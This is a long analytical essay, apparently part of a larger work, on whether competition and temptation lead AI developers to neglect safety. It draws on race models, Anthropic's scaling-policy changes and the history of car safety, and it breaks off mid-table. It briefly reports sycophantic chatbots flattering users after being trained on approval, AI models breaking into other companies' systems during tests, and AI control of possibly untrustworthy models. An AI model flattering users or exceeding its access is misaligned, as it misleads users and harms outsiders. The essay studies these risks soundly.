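Miller expects a tempted species to spend more on its pleasures and less on its children. At first sight, fertility data support this prediction. The average woman worldwide had about five children in the mid-1960s and has a little over two today. In South Korea, one of the most connected countries in the world, the figure fell to 0.72 in 2023. If that rate lasted, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before.

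The timing fits badly with Miller's claim that after the printing press arrived, people read more novels and had fewer children. French birth rates began their long fall in the late eighteenth century, some three hundred years after Gutenberg and well before any electronic entertainment. If screens led people to have fewer children, the effect would probably have shown in the United States in the 1950s, when the share of households with a television rose from about one in ten in 1950 to nearly nine in ten in 1960. Over the same decade, American fertility climbed to the peak of the baby boom, at more than 3.5 children per woman.

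Television can lower fertility in another way. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) followed the gradual spread of the Globo network across Brazil and found that women had fewer children where its signal was available. Most heroines of Globo's soap operas had one child or none, and parents in those areas named their babies after the characters. Viewers seem to have wanted the lives they saw on television and imitated them, whereas in Miller's account watching those lives would have been a substitute for living them.

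Time-use data support Miller better. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues estimated that improvements in gaming and other recreational computing explained roughly half the increase in young American men's leisure after 2004 and reduced their working hours by 1.5% to 3%. This effect is in the direction Miller predicted, but it falls far short of extinction.

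Spending suggests that people don't put fun ahead of survival. The world spent nearly $10 trillion on health in 2022, about fifty times what it spent on video games. Governments and insurers pay much of that, so it partly reflects what people commit to in advance rather than what they choose in the moment. Most of it also goes toward illnesses that patients already have. People evidently pay for survival when they can feel the threat. The figures are much weaker evidence about whether they would pay to avert a danger that has never hurt anyone they know, which is how AI catastrophe looks to most people.

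### Does selection restore resistance?

Miller doesn't expect everyone to succumb. People differ in self-control and conscientiousness, partly because of heredity, and he expects those who resist to have more descendants until most people are like them. In 2006 he thought that religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerism activists had already started resisting.

The Amish, who restrict their use of cars, television and telephones, are a fair example. Their population grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every twenty years. If such a group made up 1% of a population and kept doubling at that rate while the other 99% halved every sixty years, it would become the majority in about a century. But this depends on the children staying. If half of each generation left, the group would not grow at all. Upbringing and community influence whether they stay at least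 as much as genes do.

A century is quick for evolution, but AI developers release new models every few months. Selection might eventually produce people who can resist any entertainment available in 2026, but by 2126 they would face newer entertainment that they might not be able to resist.

Kaj Sotala argues in *Technology will destroy human nature* that the winners might also lose much of what makes survival worth having. He begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands no longer had to make protein coats or do anything else except replicate. Those that copied themselves fastest took over, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220.

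Sotala thinks human nature has been stable because people, too, live under constraints. They cannot edit their own desires, merge their minds, copy their best workers or hand over all their thinking to software. Technology may remove each of these limits. Someone having a bad day might adjust his brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem less strange, so he might adjust it again. Sotala counts the inability to build superintelligent AI as another constraint. Once that constraint is gone, he argues, AI systems that need not respect human life or property may outcompete those that protect people, just as the short strands outcompeted the long ones.

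Sotala describes two opposing pressures. Temptation leads people towards bliss, but someone who is permanently satisfied and does almost nothing would lose any competition with someone more driven. Competition favours whatever replicates best, and Sotala quotes Bostrom's fear that the fittest way of life in future could be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". Sotala's more serious worry is that the competition to survive will leave no room for anything else. Selection can therefore solve the problem Miller worries about, that people will choose pleasure over survival, while making Sotala's worse.

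The RNA experiment is weak evidence for how fast this might happen, or whether it must. Spiegelman supplied everything the strands needed and kept transferring them, and no one does that for humanity. People can also see a change coming and make rules about it. Sotala considers Bostrom's idea of a single world authority that would control evolution, but he expects every such effort to fail and gives no argument for why. A reader commented on the essay that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction, and the history of the last few centuries mostly supports the reader's view.

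### The silence of the stars

Miller also offers evidence from astronomy. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and an expanding species could colonise it in a few million years. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Miller answers that the aliens "just get addicted to computer games".

The silence does little to support the addictive games explanation, because we would also expect silence if intelligent life were rare or if civilisations destroyed themselves in nuclear wars. Miller himself mentions that intelligent life may be rarer than scientists think, in which case temptation isn't needed to explain the silence.

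Miller's resistant families also weaken his explanation. They survive, and in his final paragraph they travel out and meet one another. Suppose a thousand civilisations have arisen in the galaxy and each has only a 1% chance of producing a line that resists the temptation and expands. The chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The temptation can explain the silence only if practically every lineage of practically every species gives in to it, and Miller argues that this is not happening on Earth.

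### Direct stimulation of the brain

The products that worried Miller work through the senses, whereas a device could stimulate the brain's reward centres directly. In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) examined whether such stimulation, known as wireheading, could bring down a civilisation.

The name comes from experiments in 1954 in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Popular accounts say that the rats went on until they starved. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat a version of this in their introduction, but later explain that the experimenters killed the rats to examine them, so nobody had measured starvation. When researchers gave monkeys access to cocaine or amphetamines for 23 hours a day, however, most of them survived less than five days. One woman with an electrode implanted to relieve pain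 found that it also aroused her, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial.

Even so, Turchin and Denkenberger think reward stimulation alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Most people never try hard drugs, although they know about them and could get them. People also like variety, and pursuing many different pleasures resembles an ordinary life. Implanting electrodes costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries about a 3% risk of a brain haemorrhage.

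They ask what would make a "super-drug" dangerous to everyone. It would have to spread as knowledge or through materials that anyone can get, be easy to use, and give users a reason to share it. Its harm would have to stay hidden until the habit was common. Above all, it would have to overwhelm societies' usual ways of coping, which are to ban a pleasure or accept it in a weaker form. France, for example, has a long tradition of drinking wine, while vodka devastated some northern peoples who had no such customs.

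Whether resistance keeps up therefore depends on how much time a society has. American deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids grew from thousands a year in the 2000s to tens of thousands in the 2010s, as suppliers turned to more potent drugs such as fentanyl. Total overdose deaths then fell by about a quarter in 2024, to around 80,000. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall came from better treatment, weaker supply or the earlier deaths of the people most at risk. If resistance did return, it did so after more than a decade and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

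### A chatbot trained on approval

Turchin and Denkenberger predicted that AI would try to maximise human pleasure by finding what works on each person. OpenAI accidentally came close to this on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation illustrates Miller's false cues. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users usually approve of helpful answers, but they also approve of flattering ones, and the new signal weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured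 flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, so OpenAI went ahead.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested users' preferences directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model made people more certain they were right and less willing to reconcile. Yet participants rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

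That is the best evidence for the version about users, because it shows people preferring the answer that harmed them. The harm was an unmended quarrel, though, which is less serious than a threat to survival. Users also resisted the GPT-4o update quickly. They publicly mocked its flattery, and OpenAI acted within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, enough users missed the older model's warmth that the company soon restored that model for paying customers. Users can evidently reject absurd flattery and still grow attached to a milder form.

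For AI safety, the training that produces flattery matters more than the flattery itself. Training a model on what users enjoy makes it more enjoyable, but users cannot choose protection against a danger they do not notice.

### What researchers find sweet

Users' tastes cannot explain why people began building powerful AI long before it had many users. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told *Fortune* that short-term profit drives the research for company owners (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He said the researchers themselves follow their curiosity and pursue "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise objects in an image or make a convincing video, rather than starting with the question of what will happen to humanity.

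Hinton spent a decade at Google, so he knows the people he is describing. But he is generalising from memory about thousands of them, and he attributes different motives to owners and staff. If profit is the deciding motive, a change in the researchers' tastes would alter little, because the owners would hire other people.

People usually cite the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, on the pull of an interesting problem. In 1954 he testified at a closed hearing that the US Atomic Energy Commission held after suspending his security clearance. According to the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said on 13 April, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after they have succeeded, and that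 this was how it had been with the atomic bomb.

He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed a rush to build one. The design they knew might not have worked, and preparing for it would have used up reactor capacity needed for plutonium. A much better design existed by early 1951, and he testified that the tone of their report would have been different if they had known of it.

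The dates count against the simplest reading of Oppenheimer's remark. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test and a year before the design Oppenheimer called sweet existed. Rivalry started the programme, and the elegance of the later design mainly removed the scientists' objections. That still mattered, because they were among the few people in a position to object. Oppenheimer also had a reason to stress technical matters, because his opposition to the bomb was part of the case against him. The commission revoked his clearance, a decision the government vacated only in 2022, according to the Department of Energy.

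*Making Sense of the Death Race*, a recent account by people who believe that AI is likely to kill everyone, gives fun a smaller role than one might expect. It is part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it acknowledges that the work offers enormous salaries, "cool toys" and the respect of important people. An engineer who thinks that his own choice barely changes the risk may as well enjoy them. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

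But the supplement calls this explanation somewhat overdone and puts more weight on optimism, on ideas too attractive to give up, and on getting used to risk. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%. The supplement's comparison with anaesthesia suggests that people in a field can tolerate needless danger without enjoying it. Anaesthetists accepted a steady death rate for more than two decades before simple monitoring standards helped to reduce it about a hundredfold. The supplement admits that its claims about what AI executives privately believe are guesses.

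### Is safety work less attractive?

It is far from clear that capability research satisfies curiosity better than safety research does, and curiosity would make safety lag only if it did. Working out what happens inside a neural network is as absorbing as making the network larger, and discovering that a model is deceptive can build a researcher's reputation. The large developers also pay safety researchers high salaries. Some of these researchers could earn as much in other fields, but chose safety because they worry about the end of the world.

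However, curiosity can also distort safety research itself. A researcher who loves training models may conclude that the best way to make AI safe is to train more models. He may then neglect duller tasks, such as checking records of what a system did, or oppose a slowdown that would take away the work he enjoys. This would change which safety research gets done, even if plenty of people wanted to work on safety.

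Surveys give only indirect evidence on this question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and about 70% wanted the field to give safety research more priority than it did. That rules out general indifference, but researchers can want the field to do more safety research without wanting to do it themselves.

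The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic presents itself as the more safety-minded company, so a reputation for caution does not seem to put engineers off. But Anthropic also builds some of the most capable models in the world, and engineers may move there for its focus on safety, the chance to work on those models, or company shares.

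A better test would compare vacancies at equal pay. If researchers simply prefer capability work, safety posts should stay empty or go to weaker candidates, but if money and supervision are the limit, there should be more good candidates than places. MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, rejects the great majority of its applicants, which suggests a shortage of places. However, the rejected applicants may lack the necessary skills, and people who apply to a safety programme have already shown a preference for safety work. Someone would have to offer the same researchers both kinds of job on the same terms and record which they took to settle the question.

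## Does competition make developers neglect safety?

Researchers' preferences matter less if their employers believe they have to hurry. A company that takes time over safety may lose to one that doesn't, and a company that expects this may hurry too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

### A race between two teams

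In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill at building AI, *c* (called "capability" in the paper), and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

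A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The model treats safety as a probability, from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from skill, so one point of skill helps a developer in the race exactly as much as dropping every precaution. Skill varies between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely. If *µ* is 10, differences in skill usually decide the race and cutting precautions gains little, but if *µ* is close to 0, cutting them is almost the only way to win.

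Suppose two teams have skills of 0.8 and 0.6 and both know it. If the weaker team abandons all precautions, it scores 0.6. The leader's score is 0.8 minus its safety level, so it can be sure of winning only if that level is below 0.2. An AI with a safety level of 0.2 has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

But the leader may not need to be sure of winning, because the weaker team might not want to cut safety enough to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the weaker team needs safety below *s* − 0.2, so winning is worth less than *s* − 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − 0.2 is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *es* > 0.2. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as 0.2/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake.

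When both teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a limit of 1. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 therefore chooses safety of 0.2 when enmity is at its maximum of 1, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and complete safety when enmity is 0.2 or less. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

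Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own skill, and teams that don't even know that, perhaps because nobody can tell how hard AI is to build.

When the teams have no information, *n* teams with the same safety level *s* each have a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team's expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

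Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the chance of disaster. Adding teams usually increases it, because a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks, and because the two best teams in a larger group tend to be closer together. But adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. At *µ* = 4 and enmity 0.5, the chance is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

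In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a small lead always decides the race, teams are safest when they don't know their positions, because a team that learns it is barely ahead cuts safety to stay there. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that knowing about rivals can either increase or reduce risk. Competitors compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. In this model, knowing everyone's position is less risky than knowing only one's own, unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

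If the race between AI companies resembles the one in this model, it is a close one. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported in late 2026 that the leading American companies were often only a few months apart. But the percentages in the table aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert months into points of skill. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which isn't always true, since some alignment work has a negative alignment tax. And it assumes a single race with one winner, so a team can't lose customers over a bad product and do better next time.

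### When better safety knowledge adds risk

In that model, no competitor learns how to make AI safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rivalry between states, models competitors who do learn and finds that a safety improvement can make disaster more likely.

The model has two states, each at knowledge level 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of a technology up to its own level. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but is also the one it understands least. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The only risk of waiting is therefore that the other state may deploy first. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both states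 −1.

In their example one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, enmity is 0.3, and each has a 25% chance of learning per period. Deploying the version one level below the state's own knowledge carries a 5% risk of disaster. The risk of deploying its newest version varies:

- Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait while one is ahead, and use only the older version if they draw level.
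- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader uses the older version and the laggard waits. If they draw level, both use the newest.
- Below about 17%, both always deploy the newest version they have.

If engineers cut the risk of the newest version from 22% to 16%, each deployment is safer, but both states now deploy at once, a response economists call risk compensation. On the draft's figures, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements lower that chance, but even when the newest version's risk is down to 5%, the overall chance is about 5%, still above the original 4%.

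The result depends on several assumptions. A disaster must be worse for each state than losing, so that it has a reason to wait. Each state must know the risk and respond to it sensibly. There must also be a more powerful version that the states are currently too afraid to use. Stafford and colleagues also always pick the least dangerous equilibrium, so the states are as cautious as their incentives allow. If a developer ignores the danger, or would deploy the riskiest version regardless, a safety improvement makes the world safer. For this reason, Stafford and colleagues find that safety research is more likely to reduce overall risk when enmity is high.

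They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. They find that when enmity is high, a laggard capable enough to have a chance of winning may cut corners, and that it becomes more careful if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead never makes the leader safer when the teams know each other's skill. Both results are plausible for AI, and which applies depends on whether the company in second place thinks it can still win by waiting.

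### Less time to study each model

Competition could also damage safety research long before anyone deploys a system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the safety research dependence argument. Part of the argument concerns the ability to stop, which AI control depends on as much as testing does. AI control means using restrictions and monitoring to get safe work out of a model that might be untrustworthy. Most researchers in that field admit that it works only up to some level of capability, so somebody has to be able to stop at that level.

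Competition can also reduce the time available for safety research. Suppose racing makes AI development twice as fast. New models then replace old ones in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study each generation or use it in their work. They would probably know less when the next generation arrives, and this shortfall would accumulate. Competition also gives companies a reason to assign people and AI systems to capability instead of safety.

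For example, a company with 100 safety researchers and a year to study each generation of models can do 100 person-years of safety work on each. If competition cuts the year to six months and the company moves 20 of those researchers to capability research, the remaining 80 can do only 40 person-years. The company would need 200 safety researchers to get back to 100, and even then a nine-month experiment could not finish in time.

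At least one developer has reported that its models advanced faster than it could assess their risks. Explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

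The evidence about staffing is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, after reportedly failing to give it the 20% of computing power it had promised. But in November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs progress at the frontier, because results from weak models may not hold for strong ones and strong models can help with the research. Both points are true, so slowing AI development would also reduce how much safety research gets done each year. But faster development brings the next model's dangers sooner, as well as its help. The important measure is how much safety research is finished before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability, and racing doesn't obviously increase that.

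If models become very useful for safety research well before they become dangerous, a developer might race to build such models, then stop advancing them and put them to work on safety. However, it would have to stop just as its rivals were catching up.

By the same argument, a developer also has little reason to slow down alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two states that each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. To account for the damage to safety, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. A state whose opponent races is still better off racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. That would change if racing were dangerous enough to be worse than being dominated by the other state, a possibility they mention but leave out of their numbers.

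### What customers, courts and insurers reward

Neither race model includes a customer. Real companies have customers, employees, shareholders and lawyers, and all of them can make carelessness expensive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he thinks a company that behaves responsibly puts strong pressure on others to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

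There is some independent evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into this race as well as the race to the top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he considers even the "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks it a bad bargain. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there.

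Investors didn't panic when Anthropic delayed training its next model for safety reasons in November 2026. Its shares rose by about 7%. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had been going around over the weekend. Investors might have been buying because of the rumoured breakthrough, the caution, or something else.

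Companies also have legal reasons to be careful. Before listing its shares, Anthropic had to disclose its risks to investors, which took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models and might not be able to get adequate insurance.

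These incentives work best for harms that happen soon, to somebody who can identify the cause and make the developer pay. A bank whose AI system leaks account details can cancel its contract with the developer, sue, or both. An insurer can estimate how often such leaks happen and charge careless developers more. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to stop their systems from leaking data, giving embarrassing answers or deleting customers' files.

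Developers have less incentive to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a disease, for example, a victim who had never bought anything from the model's developer might be unable to prove that the model helped. AI models have already caused smaller harms to outsiders by breaking into other companies' systems during tests in 2026. Customers can also reward products that harm them, as they did when they preferred chatbots that flattered them.

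Even a perfect liability law would give companies too little reason to prevent very large disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has, and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at around $1.3 trillion. Suppose a company of that size runs a 1% risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Removing the risk would be worth up to $100 billion to society but only $13 billion to the shareholders. Insurance has the same limit, because an insurer can't pay out more than its own funds and reinsurance.

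One company's accident can also damage other companies' reputations. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the whole industry, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. A careless company's accident would then harm careful rivals too, and the careless company would bear only part of the damage. That weakens each company's reason to be careful on its own, but gives careful companies a reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.

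The market rewards safety, but mostly the kind customers can see. The risks that most worry safety researchers tend to be rare, enormous and borne by outsiders, and the race models fit those risks better than they fit ordinary product safety.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is a useful test because it said in advance what it would do if safety fell behind. Its 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's AI outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. In effect, Anthropic promised to pause in that case, whatever its competitors did.

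Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic said that the overall risk depends on several developers. It argued that if a responsible developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own.

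It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, such as ones that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
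| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These conditions fit the race model closely. A company far ahead can use its lead to work on safety, and a company whose rivals are all careful doesn't need to fear that they will neglect safety to overtake it. The policy doesn't promise a delay when a careless rival is close behind, as with the teams at 0.8 and 0.6. Anthropic also expects that it will often know too little about competitors to tell which situation it is in.

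Anthropic gave reasons besides competition in the post announcing the change. It said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. The policy research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by making the higher levels easy to meet, but thought that would undermine the pledge's purpose. However, Firstpost reported that the company gave *Business Insider* a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

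In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and the original pledge was meant to limit it.

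The change is strong evidence that competition affects what a safety-minded company will promise, but weaker evidence about what the company will do. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen, so it abandoned the pledge before its hardest test came. It also kept working on safety. The company had already introduced its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it considered a reasonable cost. In October 2026 it met a voluntary goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

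Anthropic's documents for investors suggested that it would not slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read them as saying that the industry had to slow down together, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. A delay of that length matters when the leaders are only a few months apart, but a company can accept it without falling far behind. This is roughly what the race models predict, since in them a company takes the precautions that keep it competitive and avoids committing to any that might lose it the race.

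## Did safety lag behind in earlier technologies?

Race models explain how safety could fall behind, but we can only learn how often it has from history. In several famous cases, the main protection came years or decades after the technology, though the reasons differed.

| Technology | Began | Main protection | Reason for the delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | Mass production, 1908 | Three-point seat belt, 1959; first state law on wearing belts, 1984 | Late invention, then drivers who wouldn't buckle up | 40 deaths per 100 million miles in 1913, 1.2 in 2024 |
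| Jet airliners | 1952 | Crash investigation and flight recorders, 1950s onwards | Some faults appeared only in service | 1 death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, 1 per 13.7 million in 2018–22 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Electronic locks, 1962 | Low priority, and fear that locks would fail in war | No use in war since 1945, and no known accidental nuclear explosion |
| Nuclear reactors | 1942 | Shutdown rods, 1942; containment buildings, 1950s | None for the rods; cost for containment in the Soviet Union | Far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal |
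| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | Voluntary pause, 1974; containment rules, 1976 | Very little delay | No known outbreak |

### Cars and seat belts

US road deaths per mile driven fell for decades before Congress authorised federal safety standards for cars in 1966, even though total annual deaths rose from 36 in 1900 to 50,894 that year. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900-2024* (2026), deaths per 100 million miles fell from 39.8 in 1913 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024. The rate fell by an average of about 3.7% a year before 1966 and 2.6% a year afterwards.

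But Americans also drove far more, and deaths per 100,000 people rose from about 4 in 1913 to 26 in 1966, before falling to about 12 in 2024. So for half a century, the average person became more likely to die on the road even though each mile driven became safer. Whether safety lagged in that period depends on whether deaths are counted per mile or per person.

The seat belt came late, although it is a simple device. Howe's article on car safety in Connecticut traces an early three-point belt to a patent that Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven received in 1955. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed a better one in less than a year, and the company put it in its cars in 1959. According to History.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*, the older lap belts could cause severe internal injuries in fast crashes. So a good belt did have to be invented, but that probably could have happened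 decades earlier if carmakers had wanted one.

Getting people to wear belts took another quarter of a century. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) recounts that American carmakers offered lap belts as an option from 1956, made them standard in 1964, and had to fit them from 1968. In 1973 regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, but they dropped the requirement the next year. In 1981 only about 11% of Americans wore belts, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a history by the CDC, the US public health agency.

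Seat belt laws quickly increased belt use. New York made belts compulsory in 1984, and 28 more states followed within three years, according to Consumer Reports. By 1997, 68% of Americans wore them. West Germany began fining unbelted drivers 40 marks in August 1984, and belt use rose from around 60% to over 90%, according to the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*.

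Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 American lives from 1960 to 2012. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reproduces the breakdown, which attributes 329,715 of these, more than half, to seat belts. Most of the improvement in vehicle safety came after 1983. Kahane's index of how dangerous the average vehicle was, with drivers, roads and medicine held constant, fell from 100 in 1955 to 87 in 1983, then to 44 in 2012.

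Safer steering columns took more engineering than seat belts but spread much faster, because the driver didn't have to do anything. In older cars the column was a rigid pole that a frontal crash could drive into the driver's chest. Engineers replaced it with tubes that slide into each other and absorb the impact, which reduced drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12%. Every new American passenger car had the new column by the 1968 model year, a year after three big manufacturers introduced it.

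Some required protections didn't work. From 1968, two-door cars had to have locks that kept the front seats from folding forward in a crash. Researchers later compared 42 pairs of crash-test dummies, with and without the locks, and found no significant difference in injuries. At 26.5 miles per hour, a dummy in the back seat broke the lock or tore the front seat out of its track every time. Data from real crashes showed no benefit either. The regulator published these findings in 1987, nineteen years after the rule took effect. Counting safety measures can therefore overstate how much safer a technology has become.

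### How flying became safer

Air travel became safer while it grew enormously. Fortune (2025) reported on a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, who measured a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a commercial flight, worldwide. MIT News gives their figures by decade.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
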